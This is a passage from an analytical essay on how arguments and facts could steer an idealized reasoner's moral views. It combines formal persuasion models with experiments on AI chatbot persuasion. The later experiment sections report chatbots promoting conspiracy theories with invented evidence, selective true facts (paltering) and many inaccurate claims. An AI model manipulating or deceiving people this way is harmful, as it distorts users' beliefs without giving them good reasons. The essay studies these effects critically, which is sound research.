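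Dai also thinks it is easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to train one to protect them from manipulation. Someone training a manipulative AI can check whether people now accept the intended view, but someone training a protective one needs a way to tell manipulation from useful discussion, and it is unclear what that would be.

One reply to Dai is that people can reason explicitly and should notice when an argument has led them to a strange conclusion. Explicit reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai grants that intuition and explicit reasoning check each other to some extent. But both can go wrong together, as when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true, and a person can also be so confident in one that it overrides the other. Another participant in these discussions thinks that reflection is dangerous and that instinct protects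 people from it. For example, a grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, and a gut feeling that this is wrong stops the theory's believer. This view is awkward for idealization, since most procedures add a great deal of reflection.

Alexander's evidence is anecdotal, and Dai's is an analogy. The number that matters is how often a false argument would convince Ana, and neither provides an estimate of it.

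### What being convinced is worth

Suppose a supplier sets out to convince Ana that eating beef is wrong. When a conclusion is true, it can build a case that convinces her 95% of the time, and when it is false, 90% of the time. She hears the case and finds it convincing. Starting from a credence of 0.3, she should move to

(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 ≈ 0.31.

If the supplier could convince her of a falsehood only 10% of the time, she should move to 0.285 / 0.355 ≈ 0.80.

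The calculation for a verdict was the same, except that the evidence was "the advisor said 'wrong'" instead of "the argument convinced me". An argument that would have convinced her whether or not its conclusion was true should move her as little as a verdict she would have heard either way. Alexander similarly says of himself that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, convincingness is no evidence, and he should stick with his prior, the credence he had before he heard the argument.

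Ana can check an argument's steps instead of trusting whoever wrote it, but a good enough supplier knows which counterexamples to the premises haven't occurred to her. The 90% rate at which false conclusions get past her already accounts for all her checking. If she becomes a better critic, that rate falls and arguments become more useful to her. If it stays near 95%, she can rely on an argument only if she trusts the supplier to argue for truths, and then she could have accepted the supplier's verdict.

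Ana can learn something about this rate without knowing which moral views are correct. A designer could have the supplier argue in one run that eating beef is wrong and in another that it is permissible. If both arguments convince her, she has accepted at least one false conclusion. If she were convinced of five conclusions, no two of which could both be true, at least four would be false. Alexander ran this kind of test on himself by accident when he read several cranks.

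If the supplier can convince Ana of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, she learns more from an argument that fails than from one that succeeds. Failure is twice as likely when the conclusion is false, so if the supplier tries its best to convince her that eating beef is wrong and can't, she should lower her credence from 0.3 to 0.015 / 0.085 ≈ 0.18. Ten convincing arguments in a row, even if their successes were independent, should raise her credence only from 0.3 to 0.42.

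This is what she *should* believe if she knows the rates. In practice, she would have to find an argument convincing and still think its conclusion was probably false.

### Twenty true reports

A supplier limited to facts can get a similar result by choosing which ones to give. Suppose twenty true reports about cattle bear on Ana's question. Ten, such as a report that cows bellow for days after losing a calf, each double her odds that eating beef is wrong. The other ten, such as a report that injured cattle soon go back to grazing, each halve those odds. Each report has the same effect whatever else she has heard.

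A credence of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. If Ana reads all twenty reports, the doublings and halvings cancel and she stays at 0.3. If the supplier shows her only the first ten and she doesn't realize it has selected them, her odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 439 to 1, which is a credence of 0.998. If it shows her only the other ten, her credence falls to about 0.0004.

The selection can be subtler than this. If the supplier shows her seven reports against beef and three in its favor, she will end up at 0.87 and probably think she has heard both sides.

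Every report was true, and Ana updated correctly on each one, but she wrongly treated them as a fair sample. To correct for the selection, she would need to know how many reports the supplier chose from. Suppose each report has a 2/3 chance of counting against beef if eating beef is wrong and a 1/3 chance if it is permissible, which is why each report doubles or halves the odds. Suppose also the supplier has twenty reports and shows her ten against beef whenever it has at least that many. It will have at least ten about 96% of the time if eating beef is wrong, and about 9% of the time if it is permissible. After she sees the ten, her probability that eating beef is wrong should therefore be about 0.82.

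If it has two hundred reports to choose from, it can almost certainly find ten against beef either way, so her credence should stay at 0.3. The same ten true reports can justify a credence of 0.998, 0.82 or 0.3, depending on what she knows about how they were selected.

### A reasoner who knows the supplier's method

Ana ended at 0.82 even though she knew that the supplier had picked ten reports out of twenty. Reading all twenty would have left her at 0.3. Knowing how the supplier picks reports doesn't always protect her, but it does limit how often the supplier can move her a long way.

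*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) explains this with a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to run, but must report the full result. The judge knows what the prosecutor chose and why.

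If the prosecutor runs a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30% of the time. He gets more convictions with a biased investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. The probability of a result that points to guilt is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. When the judge sees that result, her credence that the defendant is guilty is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

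He can't do better than 60%, however he designs the investigation, because a judge who updates by Bayes' rule must expect her credence to stay the same on average. Here it goes to 0.5 with probability 0.6 and to 0 with probability 0.4, which averages to her prior of 0.3. If it reached 0.5 more than 60% of the time, the average would exceed 0.3 even if it fell to 0 the rest of the time. In general, the chance that her credence reaches some threshold can't exceed her prior divided by that threshold.

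The same limit applies to Ana if she understands how the supplier picks its facts. If her credence that eating beef is wrong starts at 0.3, the supplier has at most a 60% chance of raising it to 0.5, a 33% chance of raising it to 0.9, and a 30% chance of raising it to 0.99. The chances of reaching 0.9 or 0.99 come mostly from cases in which eating beef really is wrong. If it is permissible, the supplier can bring her to 0.9 at most about 5% of the time. So a reasoner like Ana is a counterexample to the claim that some argument or set of facts can lead a reasoner to any conclusion, at least if the supplier has to use a method she understands.

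The rule also protects firm beliefs. If Ana has a credence of 0.01 that torturing a dog for fun is permissible, any such supplier has at most a 2% chance of raising it to 0.5.

The protection depends on strong assumptions. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor cannot hide a result once he has it, unlike a supplier that reads two hundred reports and shows Ana ten. Kamenica (2019) restricts the subject to decision makers who "understand how information is generated" and update by Bayes' rule. Little (2023), an overview of formal work on persuasion, makes a similar restriction to audiences that know the speaker's strategy.

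### What silence reveals

A supplier that can hide results but can't lie may still have to reveal them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. A buyer who knows this should be suspicious of a seller who keeps quiet.

Suppose a supplier wants Ana to keep eating beef and knows what share of farms burn off horn buds without anaesthetic. Ana thinks the share is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The supplier can show her proof of the share or say nothing.

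If Ana learned nothing from the supplier's silence, she would assume the average share, 50%. A supplier that knew the share was 0 or 25% would then want to show her, since either would look better than 50%. So if it is silent, she can infer that the share is 50, 75 or 100%, which averages to 75%. But then a supplier that knew the share was 50% would also want to show her. That leaves 75 and 100%, which average to 87.5%, so a supplier that knew the share was 75% would show her too. Only a supplier that knew the share was 100% would have no reason to speak, so Ana should take silence to mean 100%. Because she is suspicious of silence, she learns the share whether or not the supplier reveals it.

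For this to work, Ana has to know that the supplier has the figure, that showing it costs nothing, and what the supplier wants her to believe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the supplier never learned the figure. It might then be silent because it doesn't know, so a supplier that knew the share was 75% or 100% could keep quiet, and Ana's best guess after silence would be about 61%.

Adding an informant can also leave the audience worse off when verifiable information is costly to disclose. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that each informant may then reveal less because others are also revealing information.

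Ana finds it even harder to infer anything from the arguments a supplier leaves out than from the facts. She knows that farms either use anaesthetic or don't, so she can notice that nobody has given her the figure. But she can't notice that nobody has mentioned the fireworks counterexample, which would have weakened her principle about suffering, unless she thinks of it herself. She needs the supplier largely because she can't list all the relevant arguments on her own.

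### New stories about known facts

Arguments often give people a new way to understand facts they already have. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a persuader who does this without supplying new data. He offers what they call a model, an account of how probable the known data would be if each possible answer were true.

They assume that the audience already has a default model and will switch to another if it makes the data at least as probable. They call the probability of the data under a model that model's fit, and calculate it using the audience's prior credences. In their example, Pat is considering a mutual fund. He thinks that 20% of such funds are good and will invest if his credence that this one is good reaches 50%. The fund had high returns last year. Under Pat's default model, 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, so the model's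 fit is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. His credence that the fund is good is 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 43%, so he doesn't invest.

A broker who earns a commission could tell Pat that high returns prove the fund is good. But then only 20% of funds would have high returns, which fits worse than the 35% under his default, so Pat finds the claim too good to be true. She does better by claiming that good funds always have high returns and bad ones have them 18.75% of the time. This fits exactly as well as his default, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.35. Pat adopts it, his credence that the fund is good rises to 0.2 / 0.35 ≈ 57%, and he invests.

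No story could take him higher. His new credence is his prior, times the probability of the data if the fund is good, divided by the story's fit. The probability can't exceed 1, and the fit can't be less than 0.35 or he won't adopt the story. So the condition for a belief to be reachable is that the new credence in each possible answer is at most

prior credence / fit of the default model.

If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, the default's fit would have been 0.30 and the ceiling 33%, so no story would have made him invest.

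The ceiling looks similar to Kamenica and Gentzkow's limit but protects Pat much less. Their judge's credence can't rise under every possible finding of the investigation. The broker can raise Pat's credence whether the returns are high or low, because she chooses her story after seeing them. If the returns had been low, his default model's fit would have been 0.65, and she could have claimed that good funds always start with a low year. This would have raised his credence from 20% to as much as 0.2 / 0.65 ≈ 31%. If Pat's default model is accurate, the broker can bring his average credence to 0.35 × 57% + 0.65 × 31% ≈ 40%, double the original 20%.

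A supplier could move Ana in the same way. Suppose she has a credence of 0.3 that cows grieve, and knows of a cow that bellowed for two days after losing its calf. By default, she thinks this would happen half the time if cows grieve and 30% of the time if they don't. The fit is 0.15 + 0.21 = 0.36, and her credence after the incident is 0.15 / 0.36 ≈ 0.42. A supplier could raise it to 0.3 / 0.36 ≈ 0.83 without giving her any new facts about cows, by persuading her that cows would always bellow like this if they grieve and hardly ever if they don't.

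Suppose she knows of two such cows and her default treats the incidents as independent. The default's fit falls to 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.138. Her prior divided by this is more than 1, so the ceiling disappears. The supplier can claim that grieving cows always bellow and other cows never do. This story fits the two incidents better than her default does, 0.3 against 0.138, and makes her certain that cows grieve. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this result. If an audience will consider any story and has enough data that is open to interpretation, a persuader can lead it to any belief that the unambiguous data doesn't rule out. More data with only one possible reading leaves the persuader less room.

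Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, studies a well-meaning supplier of data whose audience also hears from a biased interpreter, and finds that disclosing everything can backfire. This counts against a rule that gives Ana as many facts as possible.

### When the true story loses

Hearing the true story as well often doesn't protect an audience from a false one. In another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. Her chance of success has in fact been the same every time, and an investor who believes this will give her sixth startup a 57% chance. A persuader says that she changed after the second failure, so that only the last three results count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The five results have a probability of 1.7% under the true story and 8.3% under the false one. The investor has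 heard both stories and prefers the false one because it fits the results better. If he is willing to consider any story at all, a persuader can raise his estimate to 99%.

The persuader wins because he made up his story after seeing the results, so he could fit it to them. The true story has to allow for luck, so it fits the results badly whenever luck played a large part.

One remedy is to let two persuaders compete, which often brings out the truth when they can only reveal or withhold information. But when they compete with stories that explain the data, each needs a story that the other can't beat, and the story that fits best makes the data inevitable whatever the answer is. If Ana hears skilled advocates for both sides, she may come to believe that cows bellow for two days whether or not they grieve. She would then go back to 0.3, even though the evidence was informative and she had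 used it to reach 0.42 by herself.

In a procedure that uses arguments, a supplier who only wants to leave Ana with accurate beliefs might even choose bad arguments, because telling her something false may work better. Suppose someone wants the investor to hold the accurate estimate of 57%. If she tells him the true story, her opponent can still bring him to 99%. But if she tells him an untrue story that leads to 57% and fits the results 29 times better than the true one, her opponent can bring him to at most 76%.

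### What the models assume about a mind

These results come from opposite assumptions about what the audience notices. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed his investigation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's audience ignores both what the persuader stands to gain and that he picked his story after seeing the data. Real people are probably somewhere in between. They know that brokers earn commissions, but they don't allow for this enough, according to evidence that Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite.

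More suspicion doesn't simply solve the problem, because if Ana demands a better fit from suppliers with something to gain, she will respond less to all data, including data she ought to respond to.

For a procedure like Ana's, the assumption about priors matters most. Pat's broker can't tell him that 40% of funds are good, because his 20% comes from knowledge she can't change. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if the persuader could propose the prior as well, he could produce any belief the audience was willing to entertain. In ethics, an argument often does something close to proposing a prior. A supplier who mentions the fireworks lowers Ana's confidence in the principle she was using to judge everything else. Nothing like a record of past funds fixes how confident she should be that causing serious suffering for a small pleasure is wrong, so the limit that protected Pat may not protect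 her.

Like Bayes' rule, the models leave out reasoners who miss a consequence of what they already believe, as Ana did with the stolen bicycle. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model comes closest to her situation, because its audience can judge a story but can't invent one.

So the mathematics shows that a reasoner can be very easy to mislead if she takes each true report or well-fitting story at face value, but very hard to mislead if she knows what the supplier could have said and how it chose. It doesn't establish that any mind can be brought to any conclusion. Improving Ana's logic wouldn't by itself make her hard to mislead, since she updated correctly on all ten reports and still ended up at 0.998. Experimenters have begun to measure how much more often true arguments convince actual people than false ones do.

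## Experiments on arguments, facts and moral change in people

The experiments closest to Ana's case are about meat. They show whether arguments and facts like the ones she was given change what people eat, but they don't compare true arguments with false ones.

### Meat on the meal card

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a video, and joined a 50-minute discussion with a teaching assistant. Without telling the students, the researchers then checked anonymized records of their campus meal card purchases. In the meat group, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* (Daily Nous) reported no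 evidence that the share rose again during the two months of data.

Meat purchases fell by about one in seven, which could mean that one student in seven gave up meat or that everyone cut back a little.

The students got more than an argument, though. The video may have moved some of them, and others may have gone along with classmates or the teaching assistant. According to Scientific American, the three researchers disagreed about whether the reasoning or the video was responsible.

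In their follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer had 730 students read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discuss it for 50 minutes. Rachels argues much as Ana's supplier did, from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. Half the students also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. As the title reports, the students ate less meat afterward. Because all of them read Rachels, the study can test what footage adds to an argument but not what it does alone.

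*Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, 2023) tested an intervention that relied mainly on facts. Students heard a 50-minute talk about the forests cleared for grazing, the water livestock need, the methane they emit, and the link between meat and heart disease. A control group heard a talk unrelated to food. The researchers followed more than 100,000 meal choices over three years. The students who heard about meat reduced their consumption of it by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal. They ate 11% less beef and 20% more vegetable-based dishes. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* on the first year's results reports that the effect was strongest in the semester of the talk but stayed statistically significant through the academic year.

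The two trials measured different things in different groups of students. Nobody tracked the philosophy students' purchases for three years, so their change may have lasted just as long. The trials therefore don't establish that facts work about as well as arguments, or that the effects of facts last longer.

The talk wasn't purely factual, either, because it encouraged students to change their diets. Some may have done so for reasons unrelated to morality. A student who gives up beef to protect his heart may not have changed his mind about whether eating it is wrong.

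A cleaner comparison would randomly assign students at one university to get the argument alone, the facts alone, or both. It would also need a group that heard a good case for eating beef. Neither trial had such a group, so we can't tell from them whether that case would have moved the students just as far the other way.

### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Researchers who study political persuasion have run much larger experiments in which chatbots supply the arguments and facts. They can keep a chatbot's instructions constant, give thousands of people the same chatbot, and count every claim it makes.

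*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders. Each listener rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had strong incentives, and all except the random members of the public could win a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, four of them world champions, also chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time.

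| Human persuaders | Points they moved listeners, compared with the control group | Further points the AI moved them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The tool didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

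An average change of 13 points falls far short of "any conclusion", but some listeners changed their views a lot. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to human persuaders.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Listeners seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, since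 the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt lied to.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might be more persuasive, but the data don't show which is right. Each claim might add a little evidence, in which case Ana should respond to it while allowing for how the supplier chose its claims. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals most to a particular listener. Or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. An idealized reasoner shouldn't make that last mistake, so if it explains most of the effect, improving Ana's reasoning would remove most of the supplier's power over her.

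### Strategy and prediction

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. The models were randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction.

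That is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes to change Ana's mind by starting from motives she already has. It doesn't count against Williams, who was asking when a change of mind reveals a reason the person already had. A method can reveal such a reason without being the most persuasive method.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under the other strategies, but only 62% were when it was told to use information. The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

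This study also tested something close to the supplier that predicts how each argument will affect Ana. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least a dozen replies, and the second model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for leading commercial ones. Giving chatbots information about the listener, such as her age, politics or explanation of her opinion, added only about 0.4 points.

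So predicting the listener has helped much less than one might have feared. But the chatbot chose among a dozen replies to the same prompt, and commercial models tend to write similar replies each time. A supplier that could search millions of very different arguments might gain much more from prediction. The researchers estimated an average shift of 15.9 points for the best combination of everything they tested, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

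The shifts also fade. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When listeners in the 2026 study answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The result of a procedure could therefore depend on whether Ana gives her conclusion right after such a conversation or the following year.

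The 2026 study also measured behavior. Listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

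### True conclusions and false ones

We can't tell whether people were corrected or steered without knowing how they respond when the supplier argues for something false. Research on conspiracy theories comes closest to testing this, because most of the theories people name are false and researchers can check them.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a conspiracy theory and their evidence for it, and then had GPT-4 Turbo reply with counterevidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. The success was limited, since most participants still believed the theory afterward (Science News, *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*).

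*Science*, which published the paper, has since issued an expression of concern about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the team had applied its screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues posted in September 2026 still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

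Later experiments tried to find out which parts of the conversation changed people's beliefs. *Just the facts* varied the dialogue in eight ways with 1,297 participants, and the effect persisted through most of the changes. The title suggests that facts explain it. But a large stock of established facts isn't always necessary. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when even investigators knew little. The chatbot still reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to New Atlas, in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, it asked people to examine their own reasoning and told them when there wasn't enough information to draw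 a conclusion.

Correcting a factual belief can also change an attitude that partly depends on it. When a chatbot debunked antisemitic conspiracy theories for American adults who endorsed them, those who started with an unfavorable view of Jews came to view Jews more favorably. The rule of supplying only facts relies on changes like this.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in both directions. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for it or against it. In the first of four experiments, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. People started with an average confidence in the theory of about 55 out of 100. Arguing for the theory raised this by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered it by 12.1, and the two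 effects did not differ significantly in size. So the average participant ended up thinking the theory was probably true or probably false, depending on which side the chatbot was told to argue. A fact-check across the first three experiments rated 91% of the theories false.

This is the less extreme worry about Ana, that a supplier could lead her to either answer on a question on which she has no firm opinion. People even rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

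One participant's confidence changed much more than the average. It rose from 49% to 99% after ordinary GPT-4o used invented evidence to argue that the government spreads chemicals from airplanes to control people's behavior. It fell to 10% after a second conversation rebutted the false claims.

There was some advantage for the truth in large changes. The chatbot moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, but only 7% when it argued for it. Suppose Ana responds to arguments the way these people did, that the chatbot is equally likely to take either side, and that she treats a shift of 40 points as being convinced. A true conclusion then has a 16% chance of convincing her and a false one a 7% chance. If she starts at 0.3 and a single argument takes her to 0.7, her credence should really be only

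(0.3 × 0.16) / (0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.07) = 0.048 / 0.097 ≈ 0.49.

Even this difference may overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because the true side almost always involved talking someone out of a theory. The difference could come mostly from debunking being easier than persuading.

### What a rule of truthfulness does

In their third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate claims. Arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguments for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when the same model didn't have this instruction.

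Part of this came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations in which the chatbot was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. Even when it did try, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. So requiring true claims weakened the false side more than the true one, which is what a designer would want.

It didn't completely stop the false side from persuading people. In the two experiments without the rule, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations that scored highest for accuracy still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The researchers call this paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, for example by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. The supplier misled Ana this way with ten true reports about cattle, and the experiments show that the tactic works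 on real people.

The last experiment used four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories effectively. GPT-5.2 mostly refused and argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot was supposed to raise it. A supplier can therefore be hard to misuse in this way. But GPT-5.2's training determined which side people heard, so a designer who relied on this resistance would be trusting whoever trained the model.

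People were more careful about what they said in public. The researchers asked them to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 24 percentage points. After a chatbot argued for the theory, that proportion barely rose with three of the models and fell with GPT-5.2. In an idealization procedure, Ana might give a more cautious answer if asked what she would be willing to tell other people than if asked what she believed.

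Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, people who heard the case for the theory and then a rebuttal ended up about 6 points below where they had started. They had also learned that the chatbot had misled them, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rebuttal from that of lost trust. Either way, most of them did not correct themselves during the original conversation and needed someone else to correct them.

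### Advice on moral dilemmas

Most of these experiments concern policy or matters of fact. The quality of the reasons may matter less when the question is moral. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people who take an AI's moral advice are convinced by its reasons or just defer to it. In the first, people facing everyday dilemmas rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI but were equally persuaded by both. In the third, a chatbot gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation.

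Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each piece of advice by whether it seems good enough, rather than by the adviser's past performance.

If idealized Ana responded in the same way, supplying an argument would differ little from supplying a verdict. She would accept "eating beef is wrong" about as readily with the argument as without it, unless the argument was bad enough to put her off. The designer could test for this by removing the reasons and checking whether she still changed her mind.

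The political experiments seem to show the opposite, because a chatbot was more persuasive when it gave more information. The simplest explanation is that people often lack facts about a policy but usually already know the facts of an everyday moral dilemma. Ana's question involves both facts and moral judgment. She might need the film to learn what happens to calves, but she can't learn from any film whether a small pleasure justifies it.

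*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) suggests that people in many countries defer to AI. Its 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more than artificial ones, but they still moved their moral judgments toward the AI's advice. They did so especially when the advice was deontological, appealing to duties and rules more than to the best overall outcome. If Ana shared this tendency, a supplier could choose whichever kind of advice she was more likely to take.

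### From these participants to idealized Ana

The people in these experiments had a few minutes, reasoned as people ordinarily do and had no particular incentive to check what they heard. Idealized Ana could stop after each claim and look for a counterexample. That should make her harder to mislead, but extra time also lets a supplier say more. Nobody has measured what happens after a thousand conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. The formal limits on persuasion don't settle that question either, because they assume the listener understands how the supplier chose its evidence.

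Some evidence suggests which improvements would protect Ana. Across four pooled experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, more educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and frequent users of AI were harder still. The strongest predictor was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more were easier to persuade in either direction. A designer who gave Ana a better education but also told her that the supplier was reliable might therefore make her easier to persuade overall.

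It is also hard to tell whether a person who changed her mind was corrected. A student who read Rachels and stopped buying beef may have understood the argument, been sickened by the footage, or wanted to agree with her teaching assistant, and her receipts would look the same in each case. An experimenter could learn more by asking her a month later about something the class never mentioned, such as Hills's down pillows. If she understood the argument, she should object to plucking live geese for them, but a mere aversion to beef would give her no reason to.

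## Rules for deciding which arguments to admit

The conspiracy experiments moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from it, so a procedure that lets Ana hear arguments needs a way to exclude those that would persuade her without giving her good reasons. Arbital would rely on "meta-level conditions that we would endorse" to exclude arguments that are "hacking my brain".

Hypnotic patterns of pixels are easy to exclude because nobody mistakes them for reasons. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written about the problems of defining value by idealization, gives a harder case. Suppose a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He would now call this brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would say it had opened his eyes. If his idealized self must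 have read everything, that self has to be an egoist.

Carlsmith considers a test that rejects persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content, which is close to how we defined steering. He finds it too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. People love their home towns and would have loved different ones if they had grown up there, yet few would call that love illegitimate. The novel may convert people precisely because of what it says, in which case the test would admit it.

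### Who applies the conditions

Suppose one of Ana's conditions on Monday is that nothing may change her mind about beef by disgusting her. The supplier then argues, calmly and with examples, that disgust is often an early sign of a real wrong. The argument is allowed because it doesn't disgust her, and it convinces her to drop the condition. On Tuesday the supplier shows her a slaughterhouse film, which her new conditions allow. The supplier has followed the rules at each step and still used the method she ruled out on Monday.

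Arbital's theory may not prevent this, because the conditions are the ones she *would* endorse. That suggests she gets to think about them before endorsing them, and some rule has to govern that thinking. The theory does imply that hearing a later argument couldn't change Monday's conditions, just as taking a pill can't change what is right.

Yudkowsky deals with the same regress in defining wisdom. You can't find out what wisdom is by asking how you would define it if you were wiser, because you need the definition to know what "wiser" means. He illustrates this with a nonsense word, asking how you would define "flongy" if you were flongier. But you can start by asking how you would define wisdom if you knew more and thought faster. You then imagine yourself wiser by that definition and ask again, repeating until the definition stops changing. He would also track how far each round takes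 you from your present self.

Ana could revise her conditions in the same way. This avoids the circle, but someone still has to provide the first set, and the film shows how a series of permitted revisions can end somewhere she would have forbidden. A designer could show Monday's Ana the whole sequence and ask her to approve it. She would probably reject the film, but she might also reject good sequences that she can't yet follow.

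Asking the final Ana for her approval would be a much worse test, because cult converts also approve of their conversions. Carlsmith points out that almost any process can pass it.

People can recognize some bad procedures without a complete theory of good ones. Arbital's example is "pick whatever procedure for determining rightness leads to the most paperclips", which people can reject even if they are very confused about ethics.

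### Checking premises and steps

The most familiar rule would admit an argument only if its premises are true and its steps are valid. In the defining setting, a supplier can't apply this rule to moral premises without assuming the answer. The supplier could instead check only the logic and the non-evaluative premises, and leave Ana to judge the moral ones. That would exclude fallacies and invented evidence but still admit the egoist novel and any one-sided selection of true reports.

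It would also exclude some of the most useful things a supplier could say. The comparison with the stolen bicycle isn't a valid argument, because "buying a stolen bicycle is wrong" implies nothing about beef. The supplier can make it valid by adding the premise "if buying the bicycle is wrong, so is buying the beef." But that premise is what Ana needs to think about, and nobody can check it without moral judgment.

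A designer might want to keep out arguments that exploit Ana's particular weaknesses. Arbital explains that admitting only arguments that would persuade anyone who made no mistake goes too far, because it would exclude every moral argument. A machine that cares only about making paperclips could follow every step of an argument about suffering, make no error, and go on making paperclips.

### Conditions set in advance

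Ana could write her own conditions before the procedure starts and keep them fixed. She might forbid flattery and films made to shock, and require the supplier to give the best known objection with each argument. This would stop any method of influence that she recognizes and dislikes, but not one she hasn't thought of.

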